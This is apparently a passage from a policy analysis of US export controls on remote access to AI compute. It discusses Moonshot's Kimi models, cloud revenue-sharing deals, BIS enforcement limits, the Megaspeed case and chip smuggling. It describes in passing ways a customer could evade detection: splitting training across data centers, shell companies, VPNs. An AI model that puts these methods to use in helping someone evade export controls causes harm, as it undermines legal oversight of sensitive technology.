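Such conditions would depend on what the operator can observe. If Moonshot rented whole servers and installed its own software, the operator would not normally see Moonshot's prompts or parameters, but could still measure electricity use and network traffic. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs exchanging synchronized data for weeks and regularly saves huge files. Serving customers creates many small exchanges with computers outside the data center, and activity rises and falls with the time of day.

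These signs would probably reveal a training run on all 8,000 GPUs. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because it consists largely of inference. Producing training data can look identical to serving users, except that the answers go back to Moonshot. A customer trying to hide a training run could also split it among several data centers, though the run would be less efficient.

Instead of relying on monitoring, an operator could connect the GPUs in groups of 64, with only slow links between groups, so that the cluster would suit inference but not training K4. BIS could inspect the cables before the lease began. Moonshot could still generate training data or improve a model within one group, so the design would work only if BIS were mainly worried about large training runs.

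### Kimi on other companies' servers

Moonshot doesn't need to rent GPUs for people to use Kimi, because any cloud company can download K3 and run it for its own customers. The deals Moonshot discussed with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August would also give Moonshot a share of the revenue. China Money Network says this could be the first major revenue-sharing deal between a leading Chinese AI company and large American cloud companies.

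If Moonshot rented 8,000 B300s and they brought in $470 million a year at half load, as estimated earlier, it would keep about $290 million after rent. If it instead took the 30% share of revenue it sought from hosts, it would get $141 million without renting any chips. Restricting rentals would cost Moonshot perhaps half its margin on this business, and it would lose the ability to switch the GPUs to training.

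The table covers four ways of running K3 outside the US on GPUs assumed to exceed the remote access rule's limit. To each, it applies the rule's wording, "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a Chinese company.

| Arrangement | What Moonshot gets | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company runs K3 and keeps the revenue | Wider use of its model | Probably not |
| A cloud company runs K3 and pays Moonshot 30% | Money | Probably not, but BIS could disagree |
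| Moonshot sends its own subscribers' requests to the cloud company | Indirect use of the GPUs | Yes |
| A cloud company sets aside GPUs for Moonshot's engineers | Direct use of the GPUs | Yes |

The revenue-sharing case is the hardest because, in the phrase "to or for", "for" must cover something that "to" does not. It could cover a contractor that trains a model to Moonshot's order without letting Moonshot log in. It could also cover any service that benefits Moonshot, but then even a small royalty would make a cloud company's whole Kimi business count as a Chinese rental. The narrower reading fits the text better, since a company that only receives money has no access to computing power. BIS's explanation of the rule also sometimes mentions only compute provided "to" Chinese companies. However, Morrison Foerster keeps "to or for" in describing the same provisions, so a cautious operator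 would not rely on BIS's omission of "for".

Other terms of the deal could change the answer. If Moonshot set the prices, managed the servers or decided which customers to accept, the service would start to resemble Moonshot's own business run on the host's GPUs. If Moonshot also received users' questions and K3's answers, it would gain training data produced on those GPUs.

The three American companies could avoid most of these questions by running K3 in the United States, where the rule doesn't apply. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the US instead. Even the Remote Access Security Act is aimed at foreigners using restricted chips remotely, so it would not obviously cover an American customer using K3 on an Amazon server in Virginia.

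Politics may be a bigger obstacle than export law. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). All three cloud companies sell to federal agencies. They could keep Kimi out of their government services and still offer it to businesses, but they would be paying a company that the White House has accused of theft.

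### Checking who the customer is

Operators will do most of the work of enforcing the rule, because BIS has too few people to inspect every data center. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS already struggled to monitor exports of physical chips. Renting chips leaves even less evidence than buying them, because nothing is shipped across a border. Customers can also sign through shell companies, hide their location with a virtual private network or divide their work among several suppliers.

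An order for 8,000 Blackwells is hard to disguise, because an unknown company asking for a three-year lease would have to explain where half a billion dollars came from. Smaller rentals are easier to hide. Lingmeixin, a drone distributor, reportedly financed 256 B300s in China, above the rule's limit of 214, without attracting attention for months. BIS therefore has to worry about many modest contracts as well as a few very large ones.

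The US has acted slowly even against a prominent suspect, the Singapore company Megaspeed. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that officials suspected it of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The Commerce Department also suspected illegal exports and opened an investigation in 2024. According to ABC News, the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police the following month. Nvidia stopped selling to the company around then. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

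A staff shortage doesn't fully explain that delay. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Fear of retaliation could also affect whether BIS penalizes a European operator that serves Moonshot.

Smuggling also limits what the rule can achieve. SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, about 80 times the power Moonshot's European cluster would have used. If BIS blocks rentals but not smuggling, some Chinese customers will pay the higher prices for chips in China. Rhodium Group says any coherent policy must close both routes, including one that allows Chinese companies to rent from American clouds.

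For now, Nvidia's sellers may be enforcing the restriction more effectively than BIS. They reportedly refuse to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese customers. This policy requires no government inspectors, and few operators can risk losing their source of GPUs. It also blocks rentals that the rule allows, such as 200 B300s for Kimi or a cluster for recommending TikTok videos.
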